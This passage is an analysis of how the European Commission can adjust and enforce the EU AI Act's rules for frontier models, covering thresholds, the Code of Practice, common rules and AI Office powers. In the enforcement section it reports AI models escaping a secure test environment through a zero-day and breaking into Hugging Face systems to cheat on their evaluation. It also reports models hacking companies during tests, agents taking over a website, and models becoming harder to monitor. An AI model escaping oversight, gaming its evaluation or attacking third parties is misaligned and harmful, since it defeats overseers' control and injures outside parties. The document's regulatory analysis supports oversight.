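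In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft argued that the current threshold catches less capable models than the legislature intended, and urged the Commission to raise it to 10^26, before August 2025 if possible. The company's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry in Berlin on 23 June 2025, according to an entry in Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024).

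Microsoft considers capability evaluations the best measure but, for now, wants them only as an optional alternative to computation. Its caution is reasonable, because benchmarks go out of date quickly and no standard set exists. But an optional test will mostly benefit providers that expect it to exempt them. The company also wants to stop counting the computation used to generate synthetic data, because much of that data never reaches the final training set and developers cannot easily separate out the part that does. This may be sound accounting, but it would make the threshold even less likely to catch distilled models.

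Other industry groups focus less on a particular number. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (2025), from the German digital industry association, calls for regularly revising the thresholds and, in the long term, for an approach based on capabilities. BSA (2025), which represents business software companies, objects that a rigid compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and may misidentify the companies the law covers.

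Some researchers who are not lobbying for lighter rules also object to using computation as the threshold. The research institute FIZ Karlsruhe told the Commission that training computation alone is weak evidence of a model's risks or capabilities, and that developers can get around a threshold based on it. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the thresholds for being one-dimensional and for departing from the technologically neutral approach of the older part of the Act.

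Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio support revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, according to Bertuzzi. The Act already lets providers rebut the presumption in exceptional cases, so the experts presumably want a clearer or more accessible procedure. This is a reasonable compromise if the burden of proof stays on the provider. Each company would then have to show why its own model should be exempt, whereas a higher threshold exempts every model below it at once.

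Those who worry about lost coverage have focused on enforcement rather than on where the threshold is set. Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell signed an open letter, described by the research centre CERNAI, asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over systemic-risk models. A higher threshold would leave fewer models subject to those powers unless the Commission designated the rest. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises another letter, which asks the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about how much compute they use. Any compute threshold needs such checks, because a company just above it has a reason to underreport.

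### What the Commission has decided

By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no change to the 10^25 threshold. It had planned to brief member states on an update at the AI Board's meeting on 18 September 2025, and Bertuzzi reported that it preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law. The review stayed on the Commission's list of priorities for 2026, but Bertuzzi reported that, as of April, it had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

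The scientific panel may make capability tests more practical. The Commission appointed its experts in June 2026. They met on 23 November to plan their first work on model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Tests for a capability threshold aimed at catastrophic risk would have to cover largely the same subjects.

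## Can the Commission change what developers of frontier models must do?

A capability test would bring more models under the systemic-risk rules without making those rules any stricter. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
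- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from developing, marketing or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

Article 55 doesn't specify which dangers a provider must test for, how much risk may remain after mitigation, or how long a delay must be to count as "undue". The Commission cannot rewrite the article's four duties, but it has several ways to influence what they require in practice.

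### Why a delegated act cannot introduce licensing

The Commission could not use a delegated act to make developers get permission before releasing a frontier model. None of its fourteen delegated powers covers Article 55, which sets obligations for developers of these models, and the European Parliament and Council did not add one when they amended the Act in 2026.

Even an express power might not be enough for the Commission to introduce licensing. A licensing scheme needs someone to issue licences, grounds for refusing them, and consequences for companies that go ahead without one. These look like the political choices that the Court of Justice reserved for the legislature in the case about sea patrols. Licensing would also reverse the Act's approach, under which a provider may release a systemic-risk model without anyone's approval and the AI Office can step in if something is wrong.

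The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on the largest online platforms, gives the Commission more power to change companies' obligations. Its Articles 5 and 6 impose obligations on "gatekeepers", companies such as Apple and Google that many businesses rely on to reach customers. Article 12 lets the Commission update those obligations by delegated act if a market investigation shows the need. It can extend an obligation to other services or types of data, add conditions to it, or specify how gatekeepers must carry it out. The update must address practices that are unfair or limit competition in the same way as those the law already covers. The Commission still has to propose legislation to create a new kind of obligation.

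A similar clause in the AI Act would therefore not allow licensing either, but it could let the Commission extend incident reporting to near misses or require outsiders to do some of the adversarial testing. Without one, the Commission has to pursue such changes through weaker instruments.

### Asking for evidence through the documentation annexes

Article 53(6) is the closest thing to a delegated power over duties. It lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII "in light of evolving technological developments". According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation of its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

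The first section of the EU AI Act's Annex XI applies to all providers, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The second applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, who must describe in detail their evaluation strategies and results, any adversarial testing, and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

The Commission could make these entries much more specific about catastrophic risk. It could ask for the results of tests, run with safeguards switched off, for biological and cyber capabilities, and how much time and computation the testers had. It could also ask whether the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, and which parts of the research on its successor the model carried out. Agents and reasoning models are fairly clear examples of the "technological developments" that would justify such an update.

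An entry in effect creates a new duty if a provider that already complies with Articles 53 and 55 would have to do more than keep records to complete it. The same demand may or may not create a new duty, depending on how it is worded.

| Possible entry in Annex XI | Documentation or new duty? |
|---|---|
| Results of any biological tests the provider has run | Documentation |
| Results of a biological test that every provider must run | A new duty for ordinary models; defensible for systemic-risk models, which Article 55 already requires providers to evaluate |
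| Whether outsiders tested the model and, if not, why not | Documentation |
| A report from an outside evaluator | Probably a new duty, because Article 55 does not specify who evaluates |
| Proof that the model scored below a set level of danger | A new duty, in effect a limit on capability |
| A certificate of approval from the AI Office | A new duty, in effect a licence |

The third row is probably the most useful. A company that has to explain in writing why no outsider tested its model has a reason to find an outside tester, and the Commission can require that explanation without exceeding its powers.

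Even if the documentation improved, providers would still hand it over only when the AI Office asks for it. An amendment to the annex cannot require them to file it before release.

Article 53(5) adds a narrower power to set methods for measuring what providers document, especially training computation and energy use. The Commission could use it to require every provider to count the computation used for synthetic data and reinforcement learning in the same way. That would make the documented totals comparable and easier to check. But the power concerns the documentation required by the annex, so it would not directly settle how to count computation towards the 10^25 threshold.

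Annex XII sets out what providers must tell companies that build on their models. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists items such as intended tasks, acceptable use policies, architecture and training data, but nothing specifically about dangerous capabilities. The Commission could require providers to disclose known failure modes, or to warn customers which safeguards stop working when they give the model new tools. Including detailed results on weapons would be unwise, because every company that integrates the model would receive them.

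### What the Code of Practice requires

The Code of Practice explains what Article 55 requires in far more detail than the annexes do. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for companies that sign. The research centre CSET called the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

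Whatever other risks it finds, a signatory must examine the four named in the Code: weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation. The weapons and cyber entries cover models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the damage they can do. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes listed in the chapter include deception, self-replication, and a model creating or improving other AI systems on its own.

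For each of these risks, the company must define **risk tiers**, which are measurable levels based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be a level the model has not yet reached. In biology, for example, a tier 1 model might add nothing to what a search engine offers, a tier 2 model might help a novice make a known pathogen, and a tier 3 model might help an expert design a new one. If a new model reaches tier 2, the company applies the safeguards it planned for that tier, such as filtering answers or limiting access to vetted users. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case tests are weak or safeguards fail.

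The company sets out the tiers and planned safeguards in a **Safety and Security Framework**, its general policy on systemic risk. The framework must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a systemic-risk model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and it must reassess the framework at least once a year.

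A **Model Report** covers one model or several closely related ones. The company uses it to justify releasing the model and to state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also includes evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and outlines the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office gets the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim version. The company must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

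If the risk is not acceptable, the company may not develop, release or use the model until it has dealt with the problem. This is the strictest rule in the Code. Its effect on models that a company keeps entirely in-house is a separate difficulty.

The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first incident report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

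| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

### Has the Code already done the retargeting?

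The choice of risks already focuses largely on catastrophe. Three of the four risks that companies must assess are catastrophic, and the fourth, manipulation, includes attempts to influence whole populations or very powerful people. Discrimination and privacy appear only among the examples a company draws on when it looks for further risks. The company must then decide whether such a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and if it includes the risk, it may judge it by looser criteria than risk tiers.

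The weak point is that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, and therefore how strict its rules are. It must justify its risk tiers and explain how they keep risk acceptable, but the Code sets no common threshold, in numbers or in words, for what is too dangerous. Two companies could find that their models give a novice the same help with a pathogen, and one could release its model while the other held back, with both following their own frameworks.

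The security commitment has a similar gap. Every signatory must protect its models against insiders, a term that includes the models themselves, and against a non-state group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must protect them against hostile states only if it counts states among the attackers it expects. A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it covers more models each time someone releases a better open one.

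The Code's requirements for outside testing are strong for a voluntary text. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market, to its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes out) if there is one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not delay the evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. They need not give this access if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that counts as safe, which can include a model that was on the market before the Code appeared.

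A revised Code could address catastrophic risk most effectively by defining risk tiers that apply to all signatories. If every signatory had to treat a given level of biological uplift as unacceptable without specified safeguards, each company's own tolerance for risk would matter much less. Common tiers would fit within the existing duty to "assess and mitigate", so they would need no delegated act.

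### How can the Code change?

Under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes of practice, especially as standards emerge. The article does not require a vote in Parliament or the Council. A review of the 2025 Code is expected at least every two years, so the first should come by about July 2027.

A full revision of the Code might be slow, since the first version took almost a year. The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, and the experts delivered the final Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and four rounds of feedback followed. The independent experts who chaired the working groups could adopt rules that many participants disliked, but they needed the large developers to sign, which limited how demanding the text could be.

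The interpretation of the Code can change faster than its wording. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. Its July 2026 meeting dealt partly with the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). In October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the commitment about who manages risk inside a company. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist. A similar report on risk tiers could push companies towards common levels well before anyone revises the Code, though a signatory could reject its interpretation.

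The Omnibus made it easier for the Commission to endorse a revised Code but harder to impose one. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act never explained that phrase, but on one reading, such a code would have become the only way to show compliance, even for companies that had not signed it.

The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not need such approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion, and publishes the result. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still confusingly refer to an "approved" code, but a recital to the Omnibus indicates that a code the Commission has assessed as adequate is enough.

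### Who signed, and what must the others show?

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The list did not include Meta or large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter item from early 2026, gave a different total of 29 signatories, also without Meta.

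Article 55 binds companies whether or not they signed the Code. A non-signatory with a systemic-risk model must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" with the four duties, and the Commission then assesses those means. The company doesn't have to use risk tiers or meet the Code's reporting deadlines.

The Code will probably influence these companies too. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate, so the obvious way to defend a different method is to compare it with the Code measure by measure. A company that has no outside testing, for example, would probably have to explain what it does instead. But to find a breach, the Commission has to show that the company's alternative falls short of Article 55, not just that it departs from the Code.

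Samwald and colleagues write in the chapter's opening objectives that a signatory's adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. At least in principle, a company could follow every measure and still breach Article 55 if its safeguards were plainly too weak for its model.

### Common rules for everyone

The Commission still has one way to make detailed rules binding on all providers. Under Article 56(9), it may adopt an implementing act with "common rules" for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office assesses the code and finds it inadequate. The experts finished the code by that date, so only the second condition can still be met.

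This second condition is better read as still available, though an opponent could argue that it also expired in August 2025 because both conditions are in the same sentence. The date grammatically belongs to the first condition, and Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep monitoring whether codes achieve their objectives. That monitoring would have little point if the Commission could do nothing about a code that no longer worked.

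The Commission would still have to reverse its positive assessment of the Code, and it would need a reason, such as evidence that the tiers companies chose for themselves had let them release models that gave attackers serious help. Signatories would reply that the test is whether a code covers the obligations, and that a lenient code can cover all of them. They would also lose an accepted way of showing compliance, so the Commission could expect resistance from the companies that had cooperated most.

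Representatives of national governments would vote on the draft in a committee, under the examination procedure. Approving or rejecting it takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If there is no such majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the draft. For measures on human health or safety, which might well include common rules on weapons risk, it must first revise the draft or take it to an appeal committee. Parliament can object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers but cannot veto it.

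Common rules could require Meta and every other provider to follow much of the Code's content, including incident deadlines, model reports and perhaps uniform risk tiers. They could not add a fifth duty to the four in Article 55, because an implementing act may not change the law it implements. A ban on releasing a model while its risk is unacceptable would be a hard case, but the Commission could defend it as part of the duty to mitigate, since sometimes no other mitigation works. A rule requiring the AI Office's approval before release would go too far, because Article 55 contains no such requirement.

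This is the Commission's strongest power over the content of the duties. It is also useful as a threat, because companies that resist a stricter Code risk binding rules they had less influence over.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight than the Code, because developers who follow it are presumed to meet the obligations it covers. Under Article 55(2), developers may rely on codes to demonstrate compliance only until such a standard is published.

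People concerned about catastrophic risk have reason to be wary of this. European standards bodies work by consensus, and industry plays a large part. If these bodies produced a lenient standard for testing biological capabilities, a company that met it would start any dispute with the AI Office at an advantage. A demanding standard would be very valuable, but the delays with the standards for high-risk systems suggest it would take years.

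The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, but doing so would open another option. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, by implementing act, if no suitable standard is expected and the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something that does not meet the request. A provider may depart from these specifications only if it can justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

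### Numbers without a delegated act

The Commission can settle a good deal through guidelines, without any formal procedure. For example, the figure of 10^23 operations, above which a model normally counts as general-purpose, appears only in the guidelines it published in July 2025. Changing the Act's own threshold of 10^25 operations, however, takes a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block.

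In practice, the lower threshold determines whether a company has any duties as a model provider, and the Commission set it without a vote. The one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model also comes from the guidelines, and the Commission was free to change it between the draft and the final text.

Mayer Brown still gave 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026, though it dates the guidelines to 2026, which may reflect an update.

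The Commission could use guidelines in the same way for Article 55. It could write, for instance, that "state of the art" evaluation means testing a model with its safeguards removed, or that "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models must be able to withstand a state-backed attack. Companies would take this seriously because the Commission also enforces the Act. Less formal answers also matter, such as the AI Office's page of questions and answers on subjects including systemic risk and the reporting of serious incidents, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026) describes.

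Guidelines partly constrain the Commission itself. In *Dansk Rørindustri*, a 2005 judgment about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act, and cannot depart from them without good reason. A company that relied on lenient guidelines could therefore use them in its defence.

Nobody else has to accept the Commission's interpretation. If Meta disputed what "adequate" cybersecurity means, the Commission would have to prove a breach of Article 55, and the EU courts would interpret the word for themselves. A signatory that found a revised Code too strict could stop relying on it and defend its own methods. The Commission also could not use its guidelines to make a company wait for permission to release a model, because none of the four duties requires permission.

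## How far can the AI Office redirect the law through enforcement?

A company needs no permission to release a model, but once the model is on the market, the Commission can demand to test it, require the company to reduce a risk, and have the model withdrawn. Article 88 makes the Commission the only enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the Commission to act against a model provider but have no powers of their own.

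### Powers over model providers

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. They run roughly from mild to severe.

| Power | Article | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluate the model | 92 | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Require mitigation | 93 | An evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk |
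| Have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 93 | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the provider | 101 | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. As Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and refusing to answer, or giving an incorrect or misleading answer, can itself bring a fine.

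Evaluation is the most useful power against catastrophic risk, because it lets the Commission find out for itself what a model can do. After consulting the AI Board, the Office can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

Before August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In the spring, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities worried European officials. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying it would make sure to get access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported in late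 May that officials were due in San Francisco to ask for access.

Article 93 lets the Commission require compliance with Article 53 and with Article 54, under which foreign providers must appoint an EU representative, but it oddly omits Article 55, which sets the duties for systemic-risk models. If a company neglects the cybersecurity of such a model, the Commission can fine it for the breach, but can demand a particular fix only after an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. The article doesn't expressly attach that condition to withdrawing a model from the market, which is far more drastic. A court would probably expect comparable evidence anyway, because EU measures have to be proportionate.

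The Act calls all these measures "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Losing the EU market would probably hurt a large developer more than the fine.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. Before ordering a measure, the Commission must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. The Commission can skip this comment period in urgent cases, for instance on health or safety grounds, so the procedure would not stop it from acting quickly against a model that was helping someone build a weapon.

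### Commitments can go further than orders

Before it orders a measure, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to mitigate a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

Commitments offered by a developer may be the best way to get more out of it than Article 55 requires. In *Commission v Alrosa*, a 2010 competition case about diamond sales, the Court of Justice held that companies offering commitments accept that these may go beyond what the Commission could impose. If the courts applied the same reasoning here, a developer under investigation could bind itself to outside testing before every release, although the Commission probably could not impose that duty by delegated act.

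This method is limited because commitments bind only the company that makes them and must address a systemic risk. A company also has little reason to offer anything burdensome unless it fears something worse, so the Commission needs a credible case before it can bargain.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but the Commission has not treated it that way. The alert must identify the provider's contact point, describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission informs the AI Board and may then use its powers to look into the matter.

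An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but ignoring one would be awkward because the Board would know about it. An alert would also help the Commission show in court that independent experts had shared its concern. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its work.

Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Public reports do not suggest that any alert prompted the Commission's inquiries in 2026. The panel may be most useful for dangers that have not yet caused an incident, such as a model whose test results suggest it could help with a pathogen.

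### What the Omnibus added for AI systems

Companies that train frontier models usually also sell applications built on them, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The European Parliament and Council rewrote Article 75 so that the AI Office alone supervises such an application if the same company or corporate group made both the application and the model. If a start-up builds an application on OpenAI's model, national authorities supervise it.

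Four groups of systems stay with national authorities even if one company made both parts:

- systems related to products under Annex I
- critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

The Office is also solely responsible for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, and these exceptions do not apply there.

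The Office has investigative powers over the systems it supervises that it lacks over models. Under Article 75a, its officials can enter a company's premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms or records. If national law requires a warrant, the judge can check that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot ask whether the investigation is necessary. The Office can also order a company to preserve documents. But it can enter only premises in the EU, and the biggest American and Chinese developers do most of their work outside it.

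Article 75b allows binding commitments, which the Office can reopen if the company breaks them, if it gave misleading information or if the facts change. Article 75c adds fines and daily penalties. The maximum fine is again 3% of turnover or €15 million for most breaches, but 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices. The daily penalty can reach 5% of average daily turnover. For the company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day, which would take seven months to reach the maximum fine of €300 million for a breach of the model rules.

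Under Article 75d, companies can see the evidence against them, subject to the protection of business secrets. The Commission published draft rules on this in October 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a total of ten years, and that only a company's outside advisers could see the file. The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026.

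Parliament and the Council did not change Articles 88 to 94 and 101, so the inspections and daily penalties do not apply to models themselves. The Office's strongest powers therefore cover the duties least related to catastrophic risk. Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, it can enforce little against these systems beyond the prohibitions and the transparency rules. After that, only the rules for Annex III uses will add much to what it can enforce.

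Still, an inspection of an AI system could turn up evidence about the model inside it. Article 75a lets the Office use what it collects only for "the purpose of this Regulation", and the model rules are part of that regulation. But the Office must state the subject and purpose of each inspection, so it could not easily use a missing chatbot label as a pretext for searching a laboratory's safety records.

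The Omnibus also made the Office responsible for assessing some systems before sale. If a system the Office supervises needs an outside assessment, the Commission must arrange it and have notified bodies carry it out. At present this can apply only to biometric systems.

### The incidents and the requests that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models, to cheat on their evaluation. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

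EU officials quoted on Euronext's website said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before telling the public. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally.

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. They went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their duties under Article 55.

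That last detail comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. He describes the Office as very cooperative until August and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their paperwork ready. The Office headed each request "Simple request for information". Under the new rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, though any answer must be accurate. Article 91, which covers models, does not distinguish simple requests from other requests, so providers would be unwise to treat a reply as optional.

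In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a report about another incident, in which OpenAI agents had taken over a German website. A Commission spokesman said there had been "many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

By mid-October the Office had sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this a first test of the Act's enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes that report, says the Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

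The Commission followed up in November, according to Uuk's newsletter, asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which extended the inquiry from the break-ins to whether developers could detect the next loss of control at all.

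*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. It had not announced an evaluation, order or fine against any model provider.

### Does the Act cover an escape during testing?

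Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the summer break-ins (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests.

The Commission's best answer is that Article 55 expressly covers risks from developing a model. Its guidelines also treat a model as one and the same from the start of its main training run. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

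The exemption covers only activity before release, so it would not help a company that was running further tests on a model Europeans could already use. If the model was unreleased, the company has the better argument. An express exemption is hard to override with one word in Article 55, and that word still has a purpose if it refers to the development of models that later reach the market.

If the Commission lost on this point, the Office would have little basis, in that case or later ones, for fining a company over anything that happened in a laboratory before release. Loss of control may well appear there first.

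### What the Office can choose and what it cannot

The Act says that the Commission "may" use nearly all of these powers, and it does not rank the duties of model providers. Failing to publish a summary of training data carries the same maximum fine as failing to test for weapons risks. So the Office can investigate biological and cyber risks first and leave copyright for later without an amendment to the Act.

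The AI Office has already partly redirected its enforcement toward catastrophic risk. Its August requests focused heavily on copyright, but its follow-up questions to individual companies have been about escapes, hacking and monitoring.

Enforcement can also clarify vague duties. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity without defining the term. If the Commission found a developer's test environment inadequate because an agent could reach the internet from it, other developers would learn what the Commission expects. Such a decision, if it survived a court challenge, would carry more weight than a guideline because it would rest on an actual breach.

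The AI Office cannot punish conduct that does not breach a duty under the Act. It cannot fine a company simply for training a more capable model, or enforce Article 55 against a developer whose model falls outside the systemic-risk class.

The AI Office is not an independent regulator either. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent, but the Office is a department of the Commission, which also runs the EU's trade and industrial policy. Fortune (2026) describes the enforcement team as part of a strategy that combines digital regulation with economic ambition. The Financial Times reported in November that the Commission is also seeking a global agreement on AI that would need American support. A large fine for an American developer could complicate those talks, and the commissioners may consider that when deciding how far to go. But a Commission very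 concerned about catastrophic risk could also push the Office to move faster than an independent body would.

Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU courts. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them and is not confined to looking for manifest errors. A challenge can take a long time. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022. The Commission would be more likely to succeed in defending a technical judgement that a model is dangerous than a new interpretation of the research exemption, because courts defer less on questions of legal interpretation.

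Staffing is a more immediate constraint. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, about one for each company that received a request in August. They would have to test models for biological, cyber offence and loss-of-control risks as new models are released. The Omnibus also gave the wider Office a large number of AI systems to supervise.

Parliament and the Council responded with a new Article 64(3), which says the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". A recital adds that this should include enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither gives a figure, and the article applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it does not oblige anyone to approve a particular budget. The Office can recover the full cost of its work on non-compliant AI systems from the companies responsible, but the Act gives it no matching right for models. Outside experts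 could help with evaluations, and the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

### The case for full use and the case for restraint

In autumn 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

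The letter, which Uuk summarises, cites the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos and the attacks by AI agents on European computer systems. It also points out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, so the EU must be able to check their evaluation results. This second point is the most persuasive part of the letter, because a company that underestimates a danger will report that underestimate in good faith, and a second information request will not correct it.

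The first argument for restraint is that heavy fines discourage companies from reporting incidents. The Commission learned much of what it knows about the summer incidents from the companies, which came forward before the public found out. If the first company to report an escape is also the first to pay a heavy fine, others will let their lawyers decide what counts as an incident. The Commission can reduce this effect by lowering fines for companies that are open, but it cannot remove it.

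Enforcement against frontier developers should also be predictable, because a company cannot plan its safety work around duties that it discovers only when the Commission accuses it of a breach. In the recitals to the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council complained that compliance had been more burdensome than expected, and they asked authorities to avoid inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. Those passages mostly concern high-risk systems and overlapping laws, so they are weak grounds for leniency toward frontier developers.

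Supporters of strict enforcement also have reasons to want clear procedures, since a fine is easier to overturn if the process behind it was sloppy. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the planned rules on access to evidence and time limits. The institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, also asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. These informants are very important when the events took place inside a laboratory. The Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints channel for them.

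Most of the arguments for restraint concern early fines and are much weaker against evaluations. The Office can evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate a risk without accusing anyone of a breach, and the results would provide the evidence it needs under Article 93 before it can require mitigation. Evaluating a model already on the EU market would also avoid much of the dispute about research. The Office would have to choose models carefully, because 36 people cannot test them all.

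## Which catastrophic risks lie beyond all these powers?

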